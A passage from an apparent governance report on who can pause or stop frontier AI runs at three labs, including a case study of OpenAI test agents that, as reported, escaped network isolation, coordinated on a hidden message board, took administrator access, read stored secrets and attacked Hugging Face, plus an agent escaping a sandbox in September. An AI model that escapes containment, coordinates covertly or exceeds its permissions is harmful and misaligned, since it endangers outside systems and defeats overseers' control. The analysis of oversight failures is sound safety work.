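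Dennis Thompson, by contrast, rejected the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing. He was asking who is responsible, whereas the just-culture check is used to decide whether punishment would help. The two positions are compatible, because a person can owe an explanation without deserving a penalty.

Streaming a show behind the wheel would not count as an honest mistake under most versions of a just culture. But the other violations Uber found suggest that the working conditions also needed to change. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that detect when an operator looks away for several seconds, alert the operator at once and send a report to a supervisor. Catching inattention no longer depends on one employee reporting another.

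The NTSB follows a similar principle. Its investigations do not assign fault or legal liability, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. Witnesses therefore risk less by being frank, although the agency's ranking of causes can still affect how the public sees a person.

### Why someone still has to answer

There is a strong argument against spreading blame too widely. If everybody shares the blame, nobody has to change, and the victim's family never learns who made the decisions that led to the death. Research that Hall (2015) reviews suggests that too little accountability can be as harmful as too much. Elish also accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because a machine cannot answer to society in the way a person can.

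The NTSB's investigation shows that an organisation can learn a lot without punishing an individual. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had put two people back in each car, kept Volvo's braking active, removed the one-second wait and created an independent safety department. But Uber was under heavy pressure, since Arizona had suspended its testing and the death was international news. An organisation that expects no consequences may change less.

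Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and Vasquez's guilty plea meant that no trial examined the company's choices. The NTSB described the move to a single operator as an operational decision by the company and did not name the person who made it.

The remedy for a moral crumple zone is therefore to name more people, at more senior levels, as the UK regime did at TSB. An Uber executive who had to approve removing each protection would have had weeks to consider the danger of cutting the crew to one person, whereas Vasquez had a few seconds to make up for that decision.

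## Safety roles at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for managing the most severe risks from their models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Like the UK regime for senior bankers, these frameworks specify in advance who may accept a risk on the company's behalf. But the companies wrote the frameworks themselves, and no regulator vets the people who fill the posts. The frameworks also give far more detail about launching a model than about stopping one in an emergency.

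### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, a Responsible Scaling Officer puts the policy into practice. The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, checks that major contracts fit the policy, decides how to interpret it and handles reports that the company has broken it.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Company experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide together whether the assessment is good enough and whether the company's plans can go ahead. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in Anthropic that chooses a majority of its directors.

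The board and the trust have to approve the report themselves only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. An extra check is sensible there because almost any developer could argue that a rival would do the same thing anyway. Dennis Thompson rejected much the same excuse when officials used it.

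The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. The officer has to approve a launch, so a refusal should be enough to hold it up. The effect of refusing a pause is less clear. If both have to agree to pause, either can keep a training run going by saying no, as in a committee that needs a unanimous vote.

Anthropic's process is slow. Outside reviewers have 30 days to comment on a Risk Report. If Anthropic finds that a model in internal use could pose much greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish a new analysis. The policy doesn't designate anyone to stop a run outside working hours, and it provides no deputy for either of the two decision-makers.

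Until February 2026, the policy committed Anthropic to preparing for incidents by writing procedures for pausing training and restricting access to a model, and practising them in exercises. The governance commitments in the July version no longer include this. Anthropic may well still have such procedures, but outsiders can't learn from the policy who would carry them out.

The policy addresses one weakness of any named post, which is that a complaint about the holder may go to the holder. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously and can choose someone other than the officer to receive the report. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

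### When Anthropic would pause

The first version of the policy, from 2023, was closer to a default-stop rule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

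Anthropic now commits to delay its most capable models in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The other is when all its close competitors have strong safety measures and it has yet to match them. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it may also pause in other situations whenever it considers this appropriate.

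The argument about competitors is reasonable against a halt of many months but weak against stopping one misbehaving run for an afternoon, which would hardly affect the race. The change also relies more on the two deciders' judgment, because the old rule would have required them to stop at a certain point and now they have to choose to.

### OpenAI's advisers, leaders and on-call teams

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends the safeguards a model needs. OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone they designate, accepts or rejects the advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

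Before a launch, the advisory group reads one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards, then judges how much risk remains, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The group can't block a launch, but since September 2024 the board committee has had the authority to delay a release until OpenAI has dealt with the committee's safety concerns.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. The company said then that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

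OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a separate process for emergencies. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, which then have 30 minutes to clear the alert or pause the activity.

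This lets people who are awake and looking at the evidence stop a run, though they are much lower in the company than those who can launch a model. All three teams get the same alert and the same duty at once, so each might leave it to the others, as in the volunteer's dilemma. The deadline limits how long they can wait for each other, provided someone on one of the teams is keeping track of it.

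A decision to shut down a model should now take very little time to carry out. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI announced in November that it can halt the output of a model in its research systems within 35 seconds of someone giving the instruction.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind gives these decisions to committees. Under the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company tests its models for signs that they are approaching a dangerous level of capability. When a model reaches an alert threshold, a governance body must approve the response plan. The framework's examples of such bodies are Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. A model that has reached a dangerous level can go on general release only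 after the appropriate body finds its safety case adequate.

In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended these reviews to the large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. It also began to cover the possibility of a model interfering with attempts to direct it or shut it down.

Because the framework lists the councils only as examples, it leaves open which of them would decide in a given case. This hardly matters for a launch, which can wait, but in an emergency staff would first have to work out whom to ask. In 2025, Shane Legg, a co-founder, led the AGI Safety Council, and Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. Google DeepMind could reduce the delay by letting one of these leaders stop a run between meetings and having the council review the decision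 afterwards.

### Launching and stopping compared

The table sets out what each company has published about the two kinds of decision.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Launch:** who advises | Internal experts and, in some cases, outside reviewers | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who prepare the safety case |
| **Launch:** who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | Chief executive or a designated person | A governance body, such as one of three councils |
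| **Launch:** who can overrule | Board and trust, whose approval is necessary if marginal risk is decisive | Board; its safety committee can delay a release | Not specified |
| **Emergency:** who stops a run | Nobody designated | Safety, security and research teams, within 30 minutes | Nobody designated |
| **Emergency:** who deputises | Nobody designated | The paged teams share the duty | Nobody designated |

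Of the three companies, Anthropic most clearly names an individual for launches, and OpenAI has the clearest rule for emergencies. OpenAI's rule relies on a deadline and a group of teams, so it partly substitutes for naming someone. A company whose public framework names no one may still have an internal rota. But a cloud provider or another company whose systems an agent was attacking would have to find the right person using only the public framework.

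### Who has held the posts

The two companies with named posts have had very different records in filling them.

| Post | Holder | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Officer, Anthropic | Sam McCandlish | 2023 to October 2024 |
| | Jared Kaplan | From October 2024 |
| Head of Preparedness, OpenAI | Aleksander Madry | October 2023 to July 2024 |
| | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Mid-2024 to spring 2025 |
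| | No permanent holder | Spring 2025 to February 2026 |
| | Dylan Scandinaro | From February 2026 |

Anthropic announced McCandlish's successor when he gave up the role, and McCandlish stayed on as chief technology officer. At OpenAI, the Head of Preparedness changed twice in the first two years, and the post then had no permanent holder for most of a year. OpenAI advertised it in December 2025 and hired Scandinaro from Anthropic.

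Other safety posts at OpenAI changed hands as quickly. The company set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with five senior staff alongside the directors. By April 2025 only two of those five staff, the chief scientist and the head of security, were still in the same or similar jobs. The chief executive, Sam Altman, had left the committee by September 2024, when OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, a board member and professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it.

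The Safety Advisory Group kept working through the gap, and a spokesperson said in April 2025 that Sandhini Agarwal had been leading it for two months. An advantage of committees is that they can keep working after losing a member. But the updated framework didn't name the group's members, so an outsider who wanted to warn one of them would not have known whom to contact.

A vacant post does more harm if colleagues believe someone is filling it, as they may when the job title stays on the organisation chart. A company that relies on a named person to decide needs an interim replacement from the day that person leaves.

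### The dispute over the preparedness team

In August 2026, people publicly disagreed about whether OpenAI still had a preparedness team. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded it at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Senior staff in existing teams reportedly took over the work, with separate owners for biological risk and cybersecurity. The company reportedly called this streamlining ahead of its stock market listing.

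An OpenAI spokesperson denied the central claim, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson added that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. In both accounts, senior staff divide the work by subject, so the dispute is mainly about whether the people doing it still form a team.

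Dividing responsibility by subject could help or hurt someone trying to escalate a warning. If a model clearly helps with a pathogen, it is now obvious which leader is responsible. But other incidents cross subjects, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which involved both hacking skill and agents acting outside their instructions. An engineer might not know which leader to call. UK banks face the same difficulty when a lending department uses an AI agent that the technology department runs.

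If all the leaders report to the head of safety, she can settle such questions, and an engineer in doubt could go to her directly. But OpenAI first said publicly that this work reported to her when it answered the Financial Times. The spokesperson's statement, as Constantin quotes it, doesn't mention the Head of Preparedness, although Scandinaro had taken that post only six months earlier.

### OpenAI's halt of September 2026

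OpenAI stopped some of its own work several times in the summer and autumn of 2026. The stoppages ranged from single runs to most of its frontier research, and press reports differ on how many there were.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | After the Hugging Face attack, paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access |
| 7 August | Found that Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical hacking abilities |
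| 18 August | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra did have critical hacking abilities |
| 20 September | Ended a training run after an agent reached an outside service |
| 25–26 September | Paused training, evaluation and tool use for its latest models |

In its statement, OpenAI attributed the August pause to the Hugging Face incident and the preliminary evidence about Astra. The pause covered reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, on models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing once a model reached the critical level. It describes the August pause as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

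The August pause therefore looks like a default-stop rule at work, but a person or group still had to judge that Astra might have crossed the line. OpenAI paused on preliminary evidence, three weeks before its *Path to Astra* confirmed the finding. A careful decider ought to act on a likely breach without waiting for proof, and OpenAI deserves credit for doing so.

Anthropic, by contrast, did not slow down that month. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that it insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to. Both companies were preparing to go public, so a delay was costly for either. Anthropic may have been right, since a company with better safeguards has less reason to pause.

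On 20 September, an agent meant to stay inside a sealed test environment got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI reported five days later that its monitoring had raised an alert within 15 minutes, that human reviewers had joined three minutes later, and that the run ended after two and a half hours. It considered the incident less severe than earlier ones but a useful warning about where to strengthen its defences.

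Detection and escalation therefore took less than 20 minutes, and nearly all the remaining time was spent deciding or carrying out the decision. If the alert was highest priority, the 30-minute rule should have led to a pause within about 45 minutes of the agent's escape. The run continued for at least an hour and 45 minutes after that. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. If it did, the delay was largely in carrying out the decision, and a named decider could have shortened it only by having a second way to stop the run.

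The wider halt came on 25 or 26 September, at least five days after the agent's escape. TechSpot says that OpenAI's incident report linked the halt to the escape. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed it was reviewing several summer incidents in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. The company said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to need to pause again.

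OpenAI did not name the person or body that decided on the August pause. Its statement and the September remarks that Condon quotes both use "we" throughout. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, briefed reporters in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but that does not show that he made the decision. If OpenAI followed its framework, the chief executive or a designated person decided after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group.

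Nothing suggests that this anonymity slowed the company down, but it makes the decision harder to examine afterwards. Nobody outside the company can ask the decider why the halt came after five days rather than one, or who judged, in the weeks before the halt, that research runs could safely resume. Publishing a name would expose that person to the kind of attention Rafaela Vasquez received after the Uber crash. A company could avoid this by recording the decider's name and reasons for its board and any regulator without releasing them to the press.

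### David Robinson's objection

A few days after the September halt, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and explained why in *The Atlantic*. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, he objected that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", an approach he thought no longer worked as AI grew more capable. He described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but thought the company was rushing from one launch to the next without taking enough care. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reports that he called its culture "broken".

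Robinson's complaint is evidence against the idea that OpenAI's main problem is a missing rule or an unassigned post. By September the company had a framework, an advisory group, a board committee, a head of safety and a 30-minute deadline, yet a run that had escaped its restrictions continued for hours. Deepwater Horizon's crew also had a written right to stop work, but nobody had used it. If staff expect every delay to count against them, a named decision-maker will feel the same pressure as everyone else.

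OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. It also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These are mostly new controls, so they only partly answer a complaint about pace and care. OpenAI gave a better reply in the week that Robinson's essay appeared, when it shelved a planned launch of Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. That decision is hard to reconcile with a culture that always puts the launch first.

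Culture and rules also overlap. Robinson wants AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one human mistake cannot cause a disaster. Someone has to write down, pay for and maintain those layers. A named decider without a backup is a single point of failure, which his model is meant to exclude, so his argument supports deputies and automatic stops at least as strongly as it supports a change of attitude.

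### Officers who are founders or report to the chief executive

Both people who have held Anthropic's post, McCandlish and Kaplan, are co-founders. A founder has advantages in the role because the chief executive will take his call, colleagues will follow his instructions, and he is harder to dismiss than an employee hired for the purpose. He also understands the technology, which accountable executives do not always do. Carlos Abarca at TSB, for example, relied on a supplier's assurances that he had not checked.

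Appointing a founder also has clear disadvantages. A founder usually owns a large stake in the company and loses money if a launch slips. Kaplan was also chief science officer when he took the post, so he had to judge the risks of research he helped to direct. The research on accountability and sunk costs gives reason to worry about this combination.

Anthropic's policy bars external reviewers of its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone there. No such rule covers the Responsible Scaling Officer, who has more influence over the outcome than any reviewer. Anthropic also recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, developers restrict the ability of all employees, including the chief executive, to get around their rules on using models internally. By that reasoning, a check on the chief executive should not depend on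 a colleague of many years.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise, and the chief executive or a designated person may reject its advice. Its members probably know which answer the chief executive would prefer, which can bias their advice. The board's safety committee is better placed to decide, because its chair is an outside academic and the chief executive, Sam Altman, no longer sits on it. But its members are part-time directors who depend on the company for information, so they may learn of an incident too late to stop the run.

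A UK bank cannot remove its head of risk without the board's approval, so an executive who dislikes a warning can't simply replace the person who gave it. An AI developer could give its safety officer the same protection, along with the right to go straight to the board or to a body such as Anthropic's trust. It could also separate two powers that safety officers now tend to combine, deciding on launches and stopping runs. A founder with a stake in the company might reasonably share in the decision to launch, as long as someone who neither started the run nor profits from finishing it can stop it without the founder's permission.

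## OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026: warnings seen, runs not stopped

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got into the systems of outside companies without permission, most seriously those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble three times since May, and each time the tests carried on or started again within days. OpenAI responded by adopting its 30-minute rule for severe alerts.

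Outsiders know about the staff's decisions mainly from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The company gave the times of many of the models' actions to the minute, but it described its employees' actions only briefly and named nobody.

The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 problems that each require turning a software flaw into a working attack. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from helping with hacking, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. Staff therefore expected some hostile-looking activity.

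### Three warnings

Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. OpenAI does not identify the team or say what the team did next.

On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using an internal service that supplied them with software as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". Agents had gained administrator access to the same service a day earlier, but responders did not learn this until July.

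The agents' activity overloaded the service, which crashed late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found the administrator access and opened a security incident. They had a rebuilt service running about five and a half hours later. They revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and told the software's maker about the flaw. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC that night agents reached the internet again.

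The repair fixed a software flaw but did not address the models' habit of looking for such flaws. The leaders in charge of the response did not know about that habit. OpenAI says that the existence of the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to them, although the on-call responders who answered security alerts had identified the board eight days before.

Nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face, which ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not switched them on for these tests. Of about 1,200 agents that used the message board, a handful considered alerting OpenAI but none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

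The attack wound down without any decision by OpenAI to stop it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of the AI-testing organisation's staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that activity fell after many agents' runs ended on 12 July. The investigators don't know why so many ended at once. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote that Hugging Face's team had detected and disrupted the intrusion before OpenAI contacted the company.

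Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. According to Willison (2026), who draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, OpenAI learned of its own link to the incident when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI's investigation had turned up. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them.

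### The stop on 19 July

The alert that led to a stop came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned unusual use of internal accounts. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and created a new administrator account on one of OpenAI's systems.

The alert came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also came on weekends. OpenAI does not discuss whether thin staffing contributed.

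The shutdown took ten more days to finish. Responders blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July. By 23 July staff had reported that all work using the family of models behind the attack had been shut down. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) that was still handling a little traffic.

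OpenAI does not explain what was left to stop on 25 July if everything had been off by the 23rd. OpenAI may have widened the order as it learned more, but the checkpoint found on 29 July shows that the earlier report was at least partly wrong. Whoever orders a shutdown needs a list of everything running and a second person to check that it has all stopped.

### Where the 54 days went

About 54 days passed between the first sighting in May and the first stop in July. The table sorts the delays into the five parts of the time to stop. The delays overlap because different people were at different stages at the same time.

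| From | To | Delay | Part of the time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: a team sees messages and internet access | 5 July: leaders of the response still unaware | 40 days | Escalation |
| 27 June: staff trace an alert to the test | 19 July: first runs stopped | 22 days | Decision |
| 5 July: staff find the compromised service | 19 July: staff link a new alert to the models | 14 days | Recognition |
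| 8 July: agents regain internet access | 19 July: next alert | 11 days | Detection |
| 19 July, 12:03: alert | 17:37: first runs stopped | 5 hours 34 minutes | Recognition, escalation and decision |
| 19 July, 17:37: first runs stopped | 29 July: last known checkpoint shut down | 10 days | Execution |

The fifth row covers three parts because OpenAI has not published when somebody first read the alert, when they understood it or who gave the order. This is the only delay that resembles the hypothetical incident at two in the morning, and it is less than 0.5% of the 54 days. A faster decision that Sunday would have protected some of OpenAI's own secrets, but the attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier.

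Staff could have stopped the run on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, or kept the tests off on 7 July, four days before it. Either step might still have failed to prevent the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July came from a model that had been in training while the first board existed. A later test of that model could have gone wrong in the same way unless staff had used the pause to understand the problem.

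### Did anyone wait for somebody else?

In the May episode, a team saw something wrong and the people who needed to know did not hear of it, which looks most like a bystander problem. Outsiders cannot tell whether diffusion of responsibility was the cause, because OpenAI has not published what the team's members thought, how many there were or whether they told a manager.

Other explanations fit equally well. The team may have seen earlier escapes get patched and come to think of the behaviour as routine, with little reason to report it. According to The Decoder, an anonymous OpenAI employee told TIME that models had broken out of test environments before and that the company always tried to patch the holes. The Decoder also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI often ran many tests at once and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data.

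Or the team may not have known whom to tell. OpenAI concluded that this sort of behaviour does not always fit its existing categories of safety and security incident. A researcher could see an agent's message board as a flaw in training, while a security engineer would look for a human intruder. Naming one person to receive every report of strange model behaviour would help, but not if the team saw nothing worth reporting.

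On 27 June, the people on duty received the alert, investigated it and reached a conclusion, but they appear to have made the wrong call. Nothing suggests that they were waiting for a colleague to act, so the events do not fit the bystander explanation.

The responders' advice looks weak even without hindsight. They knew that agents were communicating with one another and moving through the network, although the safety of the test depended on isolating them. OpenAI could have repeated the test, so a mistaken stop would have wasted time and computing power but probably done little other harm. In the responders' defense, ExploitGym was a hacking test, and as far as they knew, nothing had left OpenAI's network. They evidently hadn't heard that a team had seen an agent on the internet a month earlier, or hadn't connected it with the alert.

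One named person with the same information could easily have reached the same conclusion, just as several commanders at Grenfell Tower kept the stay-put advice before Andrew Roe withdrew it. Someone who had seen the activity in May might have disagreed. A rule that sent the alert to the research team as well as security could have brought the two pieces of evidence together, and one person could still have made the decision.

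Another warning reached senior executives. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a *New York Times* report of 29 September that two employees had emailed them months earlier, worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said that no new security measures followed. The employees spoke anonymously, but the reporters had seen the messages.

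If that account is right, the employees' warnings reached people with the authority to stop the runs, and those people chose to continue. Naming a decider would therefore not have changed the outcome, though it might have made the decision harder to forget if the rules had required the executives to record their reasons. Robbie Miller's email to Uber's executives is a close parallel, except that Miller sent it only five days before the crash.

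Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, wants OpenAI's management replaced. Dennis Thompson warned against automatically blaming whoever is at the top, but by his test these executives would be partly responsible if their refusal helped cause the attack, because they had been told of the danger.

The on-call staff of 27 June would be the easiest people to blame, and OpenAI was right not to publish their names. They lacked information that others in the company had, and the rules for this sort of behaviour were unclear, whereas Rafaela Vasquez knew she was allowed to stop the car. If the executives' reply reflected the general mood, the on-call staff may also have expected to get in trouble for stopping a run needlessly.

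### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI's account does not establish who could order a stop in June. It says the on-call staff "advised", which suggests somebody else had the final say, but it doesn't mention whom they advised. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the staff "determined" that the test did not need to stop, which would make the decision theirs. If the staff thought they were only giving advice, and the people running the test took it as a ruling, nobody consciously decided whether to stop.

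The company also does not identify who approved the restart on 7 July, or whether that person had to consult anyone. That decision deserves as much attention as the one on 27 June, because the runs would not have resumed unless someone chose to restart them, and that person had two days to ask questions.

In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. Without that reasoning, a reader can't judge a decision separately from its result. An investigator would want to know what the on-call staff thought the worst case was and what evidence would have changed their minds.

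The outside investigators studied how the agents behaved and reported almost nothing about how OpenAI's staff responded. METR explains that the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's investigation process, its planned reforms, the events of May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and almost all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. They could not confirm OpenAI's account of the warnings because they didn't see its report before it came out.

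OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a shorter account for the public, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should have". The second wording accepts that somebody failed to do what was expected of them, but still doesn't indicate who. OpenAI said in August that it was separately reviewing how its staff respond to such incidents.

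### The new rules

OpenAI has made or promised several changes to the way it stops a run:

- It is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a set response for each level of severity. Unauthorised coordination between agents is on the list, as are attempts to get round a boundary.
- It will clarify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected companies and approve a restart.
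- Staff whom it pages for the most severe alerts may end the experiment themselves, and under the 30-minute rule they should pause it unless they can show that the alert is false.
- It is building a system that would end a test automatically if the people it pages do not respond within a short time.
- It is developing tools to halt every run of a given kind across the company.

The first two changes address the failures of May, June and early July. Under the new list, a team that saw agents leaving one another messages would have to report it without first deciding whether it was serious. A rule on restarts would have made someone accountable for what happened on 7 July. Letting paged staff end an experiment removes the doubt about whether the on-call responders could do more than advise.

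OpenAI describes most of this in terms of teams. It promises to specify "which teams must be included" in a response, and in its summary it also promises clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it". "Who" could be one person on each shift or an entire department, and only the first would be a named individual.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem, and the teams then have 30 minutes to clear the alert, so a pause could come an hour after detection. On 19 July, that would have meant a pause by about 13:03, four and a half hours before the first stop and well before the agents read the 956 secrets. But OpenAI introduced the time limit as part of its monitoring of models' reasoning, and that day's alert came from a separate security tool, so the rule would have helped only if it covered both.

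OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company had used its knowledge of what the agents did to improve the monitors in its review, so they may work less well on behaviour nobody has seen before. A page also helps only if the people who receive it respond well. OpenAI got an alert two weeks before the attack, and the people who investigated it let the run continue.

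### Does a default-stop rule make names less important?

Under a default-stop rule, hesitation ends a test instead of letting it continue. With OpenAI's planned automatic termination, the 18% failure rate of five people in the volunteer's dilemma would become an 18% chance that the test ends. That is the right result if the alert was real, and the company loses only some computing time if it was false. The stop also doesn't depend on reaching a particular person or someone in a particular role.

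The rule in force since August is weaker than the automatic version OpenAI is still building, because a person has to carry out the pause, and the safety, security and research teams share that duty. The escape of 20 September showed that a deadline alone doesn't stop a run. Until the automatic version is finished, it would help to name the person who must pause the run at minute 30.

Even a fully automatic rule leaves open who may cancel the stop. On 27 June the responders had an explanation for the alert, and they might have cleared it within half an hour. They could not have claimed that the behaviour did not happen. But if the rule allows "false positive" to include behaviour that happened and seemed acceptable, they could have cleared the alert and the run would have continued.

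The number of people who must agree that an alert is false also matters. Suppose each reviewer wrongly clears one real alert in ten, clears four out of five false alarms in time, and judges independently. The options then compare as follows.

| Who can clear the alert | Real alerts wrongly cleared | False alarms that pause the run |
|---|---|---|
| One named person | 10% | 20% |
| Any one of three teams | 27% | 1% |
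| All three teams together | 0.1% | 49% |

If any team can clear an alert alone, real alerts are missed more often than with a single named person, because one team's mistake is enough to let the run continue. Requiring all three teams to clear it nearly eliminates that error, but pauses the run for about half of all false alarms. The teams would read the same logs and share some assumptions, so their mistakes would coincide and the advantage shown in the third row would be smaller. OpenAI writes that "those teams" must pause if they cannot settle the matter, but doesn't specify whether one team can settle it alone.

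A committee should require unanimity to continue work rather than to stop it, so that any one member can force a pause. This rule suits short pauses of work that can resume where it left off. For a large training run, where each false alarm could waste a great deal of computing, one named person with a duty to hear all three teams may be the better compromise.

A company that pauses half its tests unnecessarily will also be tempted to loosen the triggers for pausing. On Deepwater Horizon, false alarms led the crew to silence the gas alarms. At OpenAI, a manager with a launch date to meet might decide that a type of alert no longer counts as severe. Someone outside the project should have to approve and sign any such change.

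A default-stop rule therefore makes it much less important to name the person who stops a run, provided that the stop is automatic. It still matters who clears an alert, approves a restart or changes the triggers, but those decisions are calmer and can be made in office hours with the evidence at hand. Someone also still has to receive warnings that no monitor picks up, such as the one the internal team noticed in May, because a default-stop rule does not act on them.

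### The questions from Congress

Members of both parties pressed OpenAI over its failure to stop the runs. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation in September. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not acted more drastically once researchers knew their agents were misbehaving, and gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, thought OpenAI's own timeline supported Hawley's charge.

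The timeline partly supports the charge of recklessness, since OpenAI continued testing after its employees had seen the agents break the rules. But recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious risk, and by OpenAI's account no one person knew everything. The May team had seen the internet access, the on-call responders had seen the message board, and the leaders who handled the July incident either knew of neither or did not grasp what they meant. The charge fits the company better than any of those individuals. It would also fit the executives if, as the *New York Times* reported, they had heard the worry about monitoring and put the schedule first.

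CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* reports that Hawley also wanted the reasoning behind the leaders' decisions, which OpenAI's report does not give. He asked, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans replied that the incident was an important warning about increasingly capable AI, and that the company had investigated it extensively and published a detailed report. The statement, as quoted in ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), did not address the decision to continue testing.

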